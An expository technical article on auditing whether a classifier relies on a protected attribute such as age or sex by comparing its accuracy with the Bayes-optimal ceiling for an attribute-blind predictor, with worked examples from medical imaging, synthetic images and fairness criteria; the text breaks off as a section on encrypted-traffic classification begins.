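# Testing whether a classifier uses a protected attribute by comparing its accuracy with the best an attribute-blind predictor could reach

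## What the test claims and what it needs

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a category. It might label a brain scan "ill" or "healthy", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". A protected attribute is a characteristic of a person, such as sex, age or race, that should usually not influence the result. Developers often try to prevent that influence by leaving the attribute out of the data. This may not work, because the rest of the data can carry traces of the attribute, and a classifier that learns from examples tends to use any trace that helps it predict the label.

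To test whether a classifier uses a protected attribute, an auditor works out the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach without it. If the classifier reliably scores above that maximum, it must have used information those predictors lack, most likely the protected attribute. The auditor needs only the classifier's answers, not access to its internals. Most of the difficulty is in justifying the maximum.

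### A diagnosis that leans on age

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, trained a neural network to distinguish people with HIV from healthy controls using brain MRI scans. The network wasn't given anyone's age, but the 122 patients averaged 51 years old and the 223 controls 45, and brains change visibly with age. The researchers then trained a second, small network to predict age from the first network's features, the list of numbers into which it condenses a scan before giving a diagnosis. On controls held back from that training, predicted age correlated with true age at r = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

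Age also seems to have affected the diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average, over classes, of the share of each class that the classifier gets right. A network that called everyone healthy would have a plain accuracy of 65% here, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Their network reached 71.6% balanced accuracy on the whole group and 68.4% on a subset in which patients and controls had the same spread of ages. Within that subset, it correctly identified 65.7% of the older patients but only 36.3% of the younger ones. Another version, trained to discard age, scored about 74% on both the whole group and the subset, and identified 62.7% of the younger patients.

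Age in this study is metadata. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, use that word for recorded facts about a sample that the model does not take as direct input, such as the site where a hospital acquired a scan. The developers withheld age only in the sense that they did not supply it as an input column, and it was still recoverable from the pixels. Age is also a confounder, a variable that affects or is associated with both the input and the label. It changes how a brain looks, and in this sample it was associated with the diagnosis.

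A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but that the classifier is not meant to rely on. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo et al., 2026) lists several from medical imaging. One is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, so it looks accurate on patients doctors have already treated but fails on those who still need a diagnosis. Protected attributes can also serve as shortcuts.

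Networks can recognise protected attributes in other medical images besides HIV scans. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) took a network that had learned to detect diseases in chest X-rays and fitted a simple classifier to its features. The classifier predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, age group with 0.82 and race with 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) Radiologists cannot identify race from a chest X-ray. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) found that networks can also recognise sex and race in brain MRI scans, where people generally cannot.

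None of this proves that a classifier uses what it encodes. The clearest evidence comes from Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained many chest X-ray models and compared those whose features revealed age about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of patient age when the training data strongly linked age to disease, but by only 1.6% when the researchers had balanced the data. For race, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work in which networks built to diagnose a disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. This suggests that the encoding of race was mostly incidental to learning the diagnosis.

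The traces do sometimes matter, though. When Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased the most easily readable demographic information from the features of chest X-ray models, rates of missed disease differed less between age groups. So an auditor who finds that age is recoverable from a model's features still has to find out whether the model uses it to make decisions, and the model's accuracy can sometimes settle that question.

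### The argument

The auditor first declares a legitimate signal, the part of the input that the classifier is allowed to use. In the HIV study, this might be tissue loss that the virus causes. An attribute-blind predictor is one whose output depends only on the legitimate signal and independent randomness, such as a coin toss. The blind ceiling, *c*, is the highest accuracy that any attribute-blind predictor can reach.

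Such a ceiling exists because information runs out. Suppose it rains after 70% of cloudy mornings, and a forecaster knows only that the morning is cloudy. The best available policy is to forecast rain every time, and it will be right 70% of the time. No cleverness improves on this. Statisticians call such a policy Bayes-optimal: it makes the fewest errors that the stated information allows. The remaining 30% is the Bayes error. With more than one kind of morning, the forecaster picks the likelier outcome for each kind, and the ceiling is the average of those best shares. In symbols, for a legitimate signal *s* and a label *y*,

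$$c = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_y P(y \mid s)\right].$$

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the two-class Bayes error, which averages the probability of the less likely class over all inputs. For two classes, the blind ceiling is one minus this formula, with *s* covering only the permitted part of the input. Randomizing predictions cannot raise the ceiling, since randomness carries no information about the label. If the predictor may also use the protected attribute *a*, then $P(y \mid s, a)$ replaces $P(y \mid s)$ and the result is the full ceiling, which is never lower than the blind one.

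The test then takes three steps:

1. No predictor that relies only on the legitimate signal can exceed accuracy *c*.
2. This classifier exceeds *c*.
3. So this classifier does not rely only on the legitimate signal.

In an invented example, half of 1,000 patients are ill. A classifier may use a spot on the scan, which points to the right diagnosis 80% of the time, but it may not use age. Among the 100 oldest patients, the spot means the opposite of what it means in everyone else.

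| Patients | Spot, ill | Spot, healthy | No spot, ill | No spot, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger (900) | 400 | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| Older (100) | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| All (1,000) | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

An attribute-blind predictor's only input is whether the patient has a spot. Its best rule is to answer "ill" when there is a spot and "healthy" when there isn't, which gets 800 patients right. It cannot do better because it cannot distinguish the 100 healthy people with a spot from the 400 ill ones, so the blind ceiling is 80%. A predictor that also has age as an input can use the same rule for younger patients and the opposite rule for older ones. This gets another 100 patients right, for a total of 900, so the full ceiling is 90%.

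Now suppose a classifier that takes in whole scans, without an age column, scores 90%. The spot can account for at most 80 points of that. Age, which is visible elsewhere in the scan, would explain the other ten exactly, but so could image noise if the hospital had scanned its older patients on a separate machine. The three steps establish that the classifier used something outside the declared signal, but showing that it used age takes further evidence.

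Although a high score can show that a classifier went beyond the legitimate signal, a low score does not show that it ignored the protected attribute. For example, a classifier could use age to reverse how it reads the spot for older patients and get all 100 of them right, but read scans so badly that it gets only 650 of the 900 younger patients right. It would score 75%, well below the ceiling.

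Researchers at Stanford University and their collaborators have used this reasoning since 2019, mostly to check methods for removing confounders from neural networks. They generated artificial images in which the brightness of some blurred spots was the legitimate signal and the brightness of others was the withheld variable. In *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found that an ordinary network scored close to 95%, above the theoretical maximum for an unbiased model, and concluded that it relied on the withheld variable. Lu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, put the maximum at 83.3%, and described their ordinary network, which scored 94.1%, as "cheating". In *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used the maximum as a target and graded methods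 by their distance from it, whether they scored above or below.

These researchers also measured the distance correlation (dcor²) between a network's features and the withheld variable. It captures both linear and nonlinear dependence, and is zero only if the two are independent. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, accuracy and dcor² agreed. The version of their method that reduced dcor² to 0.003 scored 83.4%, almost exactly the theoretical maximum. On real scans and photographs, where nobody knew that maximum, the evaluation relied more on dcor².

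### What an auditor must have

To run the test on their own classifier, auditors need a declared legitimate signal, a ceiling on the accuracy achievable from that signal, a valid score on held-out data, and labels of known quality. If any of these is missing or flawed, the measured score can exceed the ceiling for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute.

The declaration is a judgement about what the classifier ought to use, and no dataset can supply it. The judgement can be awkward to make. HIV infection speeds up the ageing of the brain, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so some signs of age in a patient's scan are signs of the disease. An auditor who permits the classifier to use those signs gets a higher ceiling than one who doesn't. Sometimes the attribute itself belongs in the signal. Brown and colleagues note that breast cancer is more common in women, and that ignoring such facts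 may make a clinical model worse. It seems wise to write the declaration down before looking at the score, because otherwise anyone who dislikes the result can widen the signal until the excess over the ceiling disappears.

The ceiling and the classifier's score must use the same population and the same measure of accuracy. If 90% of patients are healthy, a predictor that ignores the scan and calls everyone healthy gets 90% plain accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy, so comparing a plain score with a balanced ceiling would give a false positive. The ceiling must also be far enough below 100% for any gain from the protected attribute to show. Ishida and colleagues cite a network that made only 0.21% errors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A protected attribute could add at most 0.21 percentage points to that network's accuracy. Medical images tend to leave more room for a gain,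 since even specialists disagree about them.

The score has to come from cases the classifier has not already seen. A network that has memorised its cases can score 100% on them without using the protected attribute, so Ishida and colleagues treat an error rate below the Bayes error as a possible sign of overfitting to the test set. Test data can also leak into training through the way the data are split. A brain scan consists of many flat slices, and if a researcher assigns these at random, slices of the same brain end up in both the training and the test data. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that this inflates reported accuracy. Splitting the data by person prevents the problem. In the early Stanford experiments, both Adeli and colleagues and Lu and colleagues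 describe their ordinary networks' scores as training accuracy, which on its own does not rule out memorisation.

Finally, the auditor needs to know how far to trust the labels. Label noise, where recorded labels differ from the true ones, affects both the score and any ceiling the auditor estimates from the same records. In medicine it can be substantial. When eight radiologists each read 500 chest X-ray exams for a study by Mottez and colleagues, on average 9 to 10% of them disagreed with the majority. The rate was similar across sex, age and race, which is reassuring because a classifier can exploit errors that follow the protected attribute. If doctors overlook a disease more often in the young, for example, a classifier can gain accuracy by using age to predict the doctors' mistakes. It would still be using age, but its score against those labels would no longer measure how well it detects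 the disease.

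## Deriving the ceiling when the data distribution is known

The blind ceiling depends only on how the label varies with the legitimate signal. Researchers who generate their own data choose that relationship, so they can calculate the ceiling exactly before training.

### Why no blind predictor can do better

A blind predictor does not have the protected attribute *a*, so for a given signal *s* the chance of each label *y* is an average over the values that *a* might take:

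$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\, P(y \mid s, a).$$

In the invented example of 1,000 patients, 500 have a spot on the scan. Of these 500, 90% are younger, and eight in nine of those are ill. The other 10% are older, and none are ill. So the chance that a patient with a spot is ill is 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8.

Now fix one value of *s*, and suppose that a predictor answers *y* with probability $h(y \mid s)$, which allows for coin tosses. The tosses are independent of everything about the case, so the chance of a right answer is

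$$\sum_y h(y \mid s)\, P(y \mid s) \;\le\; \max_y P(y \mid s).$$

The left side is a weighted average of the label probabilities, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Averaging both sides over *s* shows that no blind predictor has an accuracy above $c = \mathbb{E}_s[\max_y P(y \mid s)]$. A predictor that always gives the most likely label given *s* reaches *c* exactly, so *c* is the highest accuracy a blind predictor can achieve.

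Allowing the predictor to use *a* can only raise the ceiling, because for every *s*

$$\max_y \sum_a P(a \mid s)\, P(y \mid s, a) \;\le\; \sum_a P(a \mid s)\, \max_y P(y \mid s, a).$$

The predictor on the left must use the same label for every value of *a*, while the one on the right can choose a different label for each. The two sides are equal when the same label is best for every value of *a*, so the attribute raises the ceiling only where knowing it would change the best label.

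An auditor can't dismiss a protected attribute just because it doesn't improve accuracy on its own, since it may do so in combination with other features. *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs* (Rastegarpanah, Crovella and Gummadi, 2020), which studies how much personal information a decision system needs to ask for, gives an example with four cases, three of them negative, and two features. Always answering "negative" is 75% accurate. Using either feature alone is no better, but using both gives 100%. If one feature is the legitimate signal and the other is the protected attribute, the blind ceiling is 75% and the full ceiling is 100%.

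When the signal is a continuous quantity, such as brightness, the average becomes an integral. For two equally common classes it simplifies to

$$c = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\int \min\{p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\}\, ds,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the densities of the signal in each class. The integral is the area that the two density curves share, and the best predictor gets half of that area wrong.

### The standard synthetic images

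Adeli and colleagues designed the 32×32-pixel artificial images that later Stanford papers reused with small changes. In each image, a number $\sigma_A$ sets the strength of two blurred spots on one diagonal, and a number $\sigma_B$ sets the strength of one or two spots on the other. The classifier has to tell which of two equal-sized groups an image belongs to. Both numbers are uniformly distributed between 1 and 4 in group 1, and between 3 and 6 in group 2. The legitimate signal is $\sigma_A$, and $\sigma_B$ represents the protected attribute.

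The two draws are independent within a group. Over the whole set, though, images with a high $\sigma_A$ tend to have a high $\sigma_B$, because group 2 has higher values of both.

A value of $\sigma_A$ below 3 can only come from group 1, and a value above 4 can only come from group 2. Between 3 and 4 the two groups are equally likely, and a predictor that has only $\sigma_A$ can do no better than guess. A third of each group falls in that overlap, so the blind ceiling is

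$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 83.3\%.$$

A predictor that may also use $\sigma_B$ has to guess only when both numbers fall between 3 and 4. Because the draws are independent within each group, this happens for a third of a third of the images, and the full ceiling is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{17}{18} \approx 94.4\%.$$

In a set of 1,800 images, the expected numbers are:

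| Where the values fall | Images | Right using $\sigma_A$ only | Right using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_A$ outside the overlap | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| $\sigma_A$ inside, $\sigma_B$ outside | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Both inside | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| All images | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,700 |

The whole gain comes from the 400 images whose $\sigma_A$ is ambiguous and whose $\sigma_B$ reveals the group. Lu and colleagues looked for this in their networks by plotting the features in two dimensions. Their ordinary network separated the images with an ambiguous $\sigma_A$ by group, while the network with their correction method left them mixed.

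These figures depend on the fact that one draw of $\sigma_A$ sets both signal spots, which is easy to overlook. If the program drew a separate value for each spot, the pair would be ambiguous only one time in nine, and the *blind* ceiling would be 94.4%. A score of 94% would then give no reason to suspect that the network uses the protected attribute. It's safer to check this in the code that generates the images than in a prose description of them.

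The independence within groups also matters, because if $\sigma_B$ were an exact copy of $\sigma_A$, it would add no information, both ceilings would be 83.3%, and the test could never detect a network that used $\sigma_B$.

The ceiling on plain accuracy also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If group 1 made up 80% of the images, the best blind predictor would output "group 1" throughout the overlap, and the ceiling would rise to 1 − ⅓ × 0.2 = 93.3%. The ceiling on balanced accuracy would stay at 83.3%.

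Adeli and colleagues also added a little random noise to the pixels. The noise makes $\sigma_A$ slightly harder to estimate from the image, so the best achievable accuracy may be slightly below 83.3%, but it can't be higher.

### Narrower and shifting ranges

Shah and colleagues also used ranges of 3 to 5 for group 1 and 4 to 6 for group 2. Half of each group falls in the overlap, so the blind ceiling is 1 − ½ × ½ = 75% and the full ceiling is 1 − ½ × ¼ = 87.5%. In one experiment they moved the $\sigma_B$ spot from the bottom left of the image to the top right over four stages of training. The blind ceiling stayed at 75% throughout because $\sigma_A$ did not change.

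They were testing whether a network can keep ignoring a confounder while its training data changes, so in three further datasets they shifted the ranges themselves over five stages. In the first, the two groups' ranges for $\sigma_B$ move apart by 0.125 each per stage. In another, their ranges for $\sigma_A$ move together at the same rate, and in the last, both things happen at once. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of each group that fall in the overlap for $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the blind ceiling is $1 - q_A/2$ and the full ceiling is $1 - q_A q_B/2$. This gives the following pairs of ceilings, with the blind one first:

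| Stage | $\sigma_B$ ranges move apart | $\sigma_A$ ranges move together | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% / 87.5% | 75% / 87.5% | 75% / 87.5% |
| 2 | 75% / 90.6% | 68.8% / 84.4% | 68.8% / 88.3% |
| 3 | 75% / 93.8% | 62.5% / 81.3% | 62.5% / 90.6% |
| 4 | 75% / 96.9% | 56.3% / 78.1% | 56.3% / 94.5% |
| 5 | 75% / 100% | 50% / 75% | 50% / 100% |

By the last stage of the last dataset, $\sigma_A$ does not help predict the label and $\sigma_B$ always reveals the group. Each stage needs its own ceiling, because an accuracy of 75% would match the blind ceiling at the start of that dataset but exceed it by 25 points at the end. The calculation also fits the training results. In the first dataset, the two ceilings are 18.75 points apart on average, and the ordinary network of Shah and colleagues finished an average of 18 points from the blind ceilings.

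### The 90% figure in the original paper

Adeli and colleagues gave a different maximum when they introduced these images in 2019. With ranges of 1 to 4 and 3 to 6 and 512 images in each group, they put the theoretical maximum training accuracy at 90%, "due to the overlapping sampling range" of $\sigma_A$. In 2021, Lu and colleagues gave 83.33% for the same ranges, although five of the seven had also worked on the earlier paper. Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022) also gave 83.33% in *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, and Shah and colleagues wrote out the derivation.

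The later figure is correct. Adeli and colleagues don't show how they arrived at 90%, but they may have calculated it as 1 − ½ × ⅕, because the overlap is 1 unit wide and the full span from 1 to 6 is 5 units wide. That calculation assumes the images are spread evenly over the span. Both groups contribute images to the overlap, so it holds a third of them instead of a fifth.

The mistake changes how the experiment should be interpreted. Adeli and colleagues were testing BR-Net, a network that learns its task while a second network tries to predict the protected attribute from its features. Training penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds. They compared BR-Net with an ordinary network, a network that learned to predict both the group and $\sigma_B$, and two other methods for removing the attribute's influence. On the training images, the ordinary network and the network with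 two prediction targets scored close to 95%, while BR-Net and the other two correction methods scored close to 90%. If the ceiling were 90%, all three corrected networks would appear not to use $\sigma_B$. But they score almost 7 points above the correct ceiling, which on 1,024 images is about 70 more right answers than $\sigma_A$ can account for.

Memorisation is one possible explanation, since these are scores on training images. About 340 images had an ambiguous $\sigma_A$, and each had its own exact value and pixel noise, so a network could have learned some of them individually. Also, two of the three corrected networks still had features clearly correlated with $\sigma_B$, while BR-Net's features showed no apparent pattern. If the leftover $\sigma_B$ were producing the extra accuracy, one might expect those two to score higher than BR-Net, but the paper reports roughly the same score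 for all three.

But there is also evidence against memorisation. The ordinary network had the same architecture as BR-Net without the second network, and its score of nearly 95% is about what $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ allow together. A network that was memorising many images should have scored higher. BR-Net's theoretical guarantee also ensures only that nobody can infer the *average* value of $\sigma_B$ from the features, which may still carry information about its spread. So the published numbers don't show whether the excess came from memorisation, $\sigma_B$, or both. Testing on new images from the same program would have helped, because $\sigma_B$ could still raise the score there after memorisation no longer could.

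### Different meanings of "unbiased"

The Stanford papers describe 83.3% as the maximum accuracy for an unbiased model, which is true if "unbiased" means that the model uses only $\sigma_A$. Much fairness research instead defines "unbiased" by the pattern of a model's predictions, and some of those definitions give very different ceilings.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) compares two fairness criteria. *Demographic parity* requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute, so a bank would approve the same share of men and women. *Equalised odds* requires this independence within each true class, so the bank would approve the same share of men and women among those who will repay, and likewise among those who will default. Researchers also call these criteria independence and separation, respectively.

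On the synthetic images, the highest accuracy possible under equalised odds is 83.3%, the same as under blindness. A predictor that uses only $\sigma_A$ satisfies equalised odds automatically, because $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are independent within each group. No other predictor that satisfies the condition can do better, even if it uses $\sigma_B$, because its share of right answers within each group must be the same at every value of $\sigma_B$. Its overall accuracy therefore equals its accuracy on the images with $\sigma_B$ between 3 and 4, where both groups are equally common. On those images only $\sigma_A$ is informative about the group, so the predictor gets at most 83.3% right.

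Demographic parity is much more costly here. Suppose a predictor answers "group 2" with the same probability *p* at every value of $\sigma_B$:

- A third of the images have $\sigma_B$ below 3. All of them belong to group 1, so the predictor gets a share 1 − *p* of them right.
- A third have $\sigma_B$ above 4. All of them belong to group 2, so it gets a share *p* right.
- The remaining third have $\sigma_B$ between 3 and 4. Here the predictor can use $\sigma_A$ and get up to 5/6 right, as long as *p* is between ⅓ and ⅔.

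The ceiling is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,p + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6} = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 61.1\%.$$

The *p* cancels, so the result is the same for any value in that range. To reach 61.1%, the predictor must use $\sigma_B$, because it has to deliberately give wrong answers on images whose group $\sigma_B$ reveals. If it can use only $\sigma_A$, it has to answer "group 2" equally often in both groups, which makes it right half the time. So on these images, every blind predictor that beats guessing violates demographic parity.

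| What the predictor must satisfy | Ranges 1–4 and 3–6 | Ranges 3–5 and 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 94.4% | 87.5% |
| Uses only $\sigma_A$ | 83.3% | 75% |
| Equalised odds, may use $\sigma_B$ | 83.3% | 75% |
| Demographic parity, may use $\sigma_B$ | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Demographic parity, uses only $\sigma_A$ | 50% | 50% |

The narrower ranges make the task harder under every condition except demographic parity. There the ceiling rises slightly, because $\sigma_B$ reveals the group less often and the predictor has to give fewer deliberately wrong answers.

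Adeli and colleagues knew about this trade-off. When the attribute is related to the task, they aim for independence within each class, and call full independence combined with accurate prediction "an impossible task". Lu and colleagues and Vento and colleagues do something similar by including the labels when they estimate how much of each feature the metadata explains, then removing only the part that the labels don't account for. For methods like these, 83.3% is a sensible target. BR-Net's features can't have been independent of $\sigma_B$ across the whole dataset, because even a network that had memorised every image with $\sigma_B$ in the overlap could then reach only about 67%, far short of BR-Net's 90%.

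Equalised odds and blindness do not always go together, and demographic parity is not always the strictest of the three. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the classifier that reverses its reading of the spot for older patients scores 90%, against a blind ceiling of 80%. It satisfies demographic parity because it diagnoses illness in exactly half of each age group, yet it uses age to interpret every scan. The classifier fails equalised odds because it gets eight in nine younger patients right and all of the older ones. If it deliberately misdiagnosed one in nine older patients, it could satisfy equalised odds and still score 88.9%. A blind predictor can satisfy equalised odds here only by ignoring the spot and guessing.

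Hardt and colleagues call both definitions "oblivious" because they depend only on the predictions, the true labels and the attribute. They prove that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that people might judge differently in terms of fairness. For the blind ceiling, the auditor must also declare which features are legitimate. This makes the test harder to set up, but it allows the test to detect the use of age in a classifier whose diagnoses are evenly balanced across ages.

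A third definition, *sufficiency*, reverses the condition by requiring the true label to be independent of the attribute among cases with the same prediction. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) presents it alongside the other two. The best blind predictor on the synthetic images is far from satisfying it. Among the images it assigns to group 1, all those with $\sigma_B$ below 3 belong to that group, and none of those with $\sigma_B$ above 4 do.

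### Optimal fair classifiers and the cost of removing an attribute

Many papers work out the most accurate classifier possible under a given fairness condition, called the Bayes-optimal fair classifier. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives it for demographic parity, equalised odds and some related conditions. For several of these, the best classifier estimates the probability of a positive label and then applies a separate cut-off to each protected group. The paper also shows that accuracy falls faster as the permitted disparity shrinks.

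Their general result covers the case where many inputs lie exactly on the boundary between two answers, as every synthetic image with both values in the overlap does. The optimal fair classifier may then have to randomise among these inputs in a carefully chosen way. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the theory to more than two classes. The solution again picks the class with the highest adjusted score and randomises when classes tie.

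In this literature, "attribute-blind" can have a weaker meaning than it has in the accuracy test. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) distinguishes an "attribute-aware" setting, where the classifier receives the attribute when it makes a prediction, from an "attribute-blind" one, where the attribute is available only in training. An attribute-blind classifier may still use everything else in the input, and for the synthetic images that includes the $\sigma_B$ spot. A network that never receives $\sigma_B$ as a number therefore counts as attribute-blind and can still reach 94.4%. The blind ceiling in the accuracy test is lower because it also excludes every trace of the attribute outside the legitimate signal.

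Other researchers have looked for general limits on accuracy after a method removes an attribute from a network's features. If the features are independent of the attribute, any prediction a classifier makes from them is too, so demographic parity holds. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that this forces errors whenever the label is more common in one protected group than in another. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its rate of positive predictions and its rate of positive labels. Under parity, both groups have the same rate of positive predictions, so their error rates must add up to at least the gap between their rates of positive labels. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) adds that at least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the gap or more. On the synthetic images, the label is never "group 2"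 when $\sigma_B$ is below 3 and always "group 2" when it is above 4. The gap is therefore 100 points, and the error rates *p* and 1 − *p* add up to exactly that. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) makes the same point about diagnoses that are more common in some groups, and warns that the entire loss of accuracy may fall on one group.

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, give a more general limit in terms of information. Let *Z* be the features, *Y* the label and *A* the protected attribute. Then

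$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;A) + H(Y \mid A).$$

Here $I(Z;Y)$ is how much information the features carry about the label, $I(Z;A)$ is how much they carry about the attribute, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is how uncertain the label remains once the attribute is known. On the synthetic images, $\sigma_B$ determines the group two-thirds of the time and leaves an even chance otherwise, so the remaining uncertainty is a third of a bit. Features that are independent of $\sigma_B$ can therefore carry at most a third of a bit about the group. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links information to error rates, converts this into a maximum accuracy of about 82.6%. This bound is correct but loose, since the exact calculation gives 61.1%. A general bound like this is useful when the distribution is unknown, but when it is known, it's much better to calculate the ceiling directly.

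The same inequality implies that $\sigma_A$, which carries two-thirds of a bit about the group, carries at least a third of a bit about $\sigma_B$. The features of a network that used only $\sigma_A$ would therefore still predict $\sigma_B$ to some extent, so finding such dependence does not show that the network used the $\sigma_B$ spot. This is why Lu and colleagues and Vento and colleagues measure dcor² within each group separately.

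When the attribute determines the label completely, the limit of Li and colleagues implies that features containing no information about the attribute predict the label no better than guessing. They tested this on photographs of celebrities, with blond hair as the label and sex as the protected attribute. They removed every blond man and every non-blond woman from the training data. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of sex and hair color, an ordinary network scored 66.1%, and six methods for removing the influence of sex scored between 63.2% and 66.8%. None of the six methods removed much of the information about sex from the features.

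The 50% limit in that result applies to predictions that must be fully independent of the attribute, because such predictions can't carry any information about the label when the attribute and the label coincide. A blind predictor can exceed that limit because it can still use the legitimate signal. At the final stage of the dataset in which Shah and colleagues move the $\sigma_B$ ranges apart, $\sigma_B$ determines the group completely, yet a predictor that uses only $\sigma_A$ still gets 75% right.

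*On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) studies the cases between these extremes, where a method removes only some of the dependence on the attribute. It derives a near-optimal trade-off curve for a broad class of mathematical functions, assuming that certain summaries of the data are roughly normally distributed. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) states that if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a method cannot remove sensitive information that an ordinary network would have encoded without harming performance.

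That argument concerns the ceiling on accuracy, and a real network may be well below it even before age is removed. In the HIV study, the network that learned to discard age was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Adeli and colleagues, who used the same scans, suggest that with so few patients an ordinary network easily overfits to the effects of ageing. Removing age cannot raise the ceiling, but it can still help a particular network find the signs of disease.

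## Counting the ceiling on a fixed set of test rows

With real data, nobody knows the distribution that produced the cases, but an auditor can still find an exact ceiling for one particular set of test rows. Each row is a single case with its features and recorded label. The auditor groups the rows that have identical permitted features, then counts the labels in each group.

### How the count works

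A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. If it uses only the permitted features, it must give every row in a group the same answer, and the best it can do is to pick the group's most common label. Let $n_{k,c}$ be the number of rows in group *k* with label *c*, and let *N* be the total number of rows. The ceiling on plain accuracy is then

$$c_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_c n_{k,c}.$$

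This is the earlier formula for the blind ceiling, with observed shares in place of probabilities. Computer scientists have also used the idea to speed up searches for rule lists. Rows with identical features and opposite labels force a minimum number of errors on any rule list, so a program can discard some candidates without examining them fully. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) calls this the "equivalent points bound", and *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) applies it to decision trees.

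For balanced accuracy, each right answer counts in inverse proportion to the size of its class. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK: Where Do Flow Labels Come From?*, give the formula

$$c_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_k \max_c \frac{n_{k,c}}{n_c},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of rows with label *c* and *C* is the number of classes that occur in the test set. The best answer for a group may now be a less common label, because a right answer is worth more in a small class.

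In an invented example, a company has hired 40 of 100 applicants, and a classifier tries to reproduce its decisions. The permitted features sort the applicants into two résumé patterns:

| Résumé pattern | Hired | Not hired |
|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 35 |
| Q | 10 | 25 |
| All | 40 | 60 |

For plain accuracy, the best rule is to answer "not hired" for everyone, which is right for 35 + 25 applicants, so the ceiling is 60%. For balanced accuracy, the best rule is to answer "hired" only for P. This correctly classifies 30 of the 40 hired applicants (75%) and 25 of the 60 others (41.7%), so the ceiling is the average, 58.3%. Answering "not hired" for everyone has a balanced accuracy of only 50%, and an auditor who mistook that for the ceiling would wrongly suspect a classifier that scored 55% of using the protected attribute.

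Suppose the company hired 25 of the 30 men with pattern P but only 5 of the 35 women, and that sex made no difference among applicants with pattern Q. A predictor that can use sex can answer "hired" for the men with pattern P and "not hired" for everyone else. It is right for 25 men and 30 women with pattern P and 25 applicants with pattern Q, which raises the plain ceiling to 80%. The balanced ceiling rises to 77.1%.

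If a deterministic classifier scores 75% on these 100 rows, it gets at least 15 more right than it could by using the résumé pattern alone. Even 61% would show that it used something else. The 60% ceiling has no sampling error because it describes only these rows, but whether the classifier would do as well on new applicants is a separate statistical question. A classifier that makes random choices could beat 60% by luck, so its score should be an average over many runs.

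Memorisation alone can't beat this ceiling either. A classifier that saw the test labels in training, but whose only input is the résumé pattern, must still give all 65 applicants with pattern P the same answer. Memorised labels can help it beat the ceiling only if another input distinguishes applicants with the same pattern.

An auditor who has the classifier's answer for every row can run a more sensitive check. If a deterministic classifier gives different answers to two rows with identical permitted features, it must have used another input, whatever its accuracy. The accuracy comparison is useful when only an overall score is available, and it also shows that the extra input helped predict the label.

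### Ceilings for encrypted network traffic

Some of the most detailed work with this kind of count comes from research on internet traffic. Programs exchange data in packets, and a *flow* is a series of packets from one connection. Encryption hides the content, so classifiers use features such as packet sizes to predict which application produced a flow.

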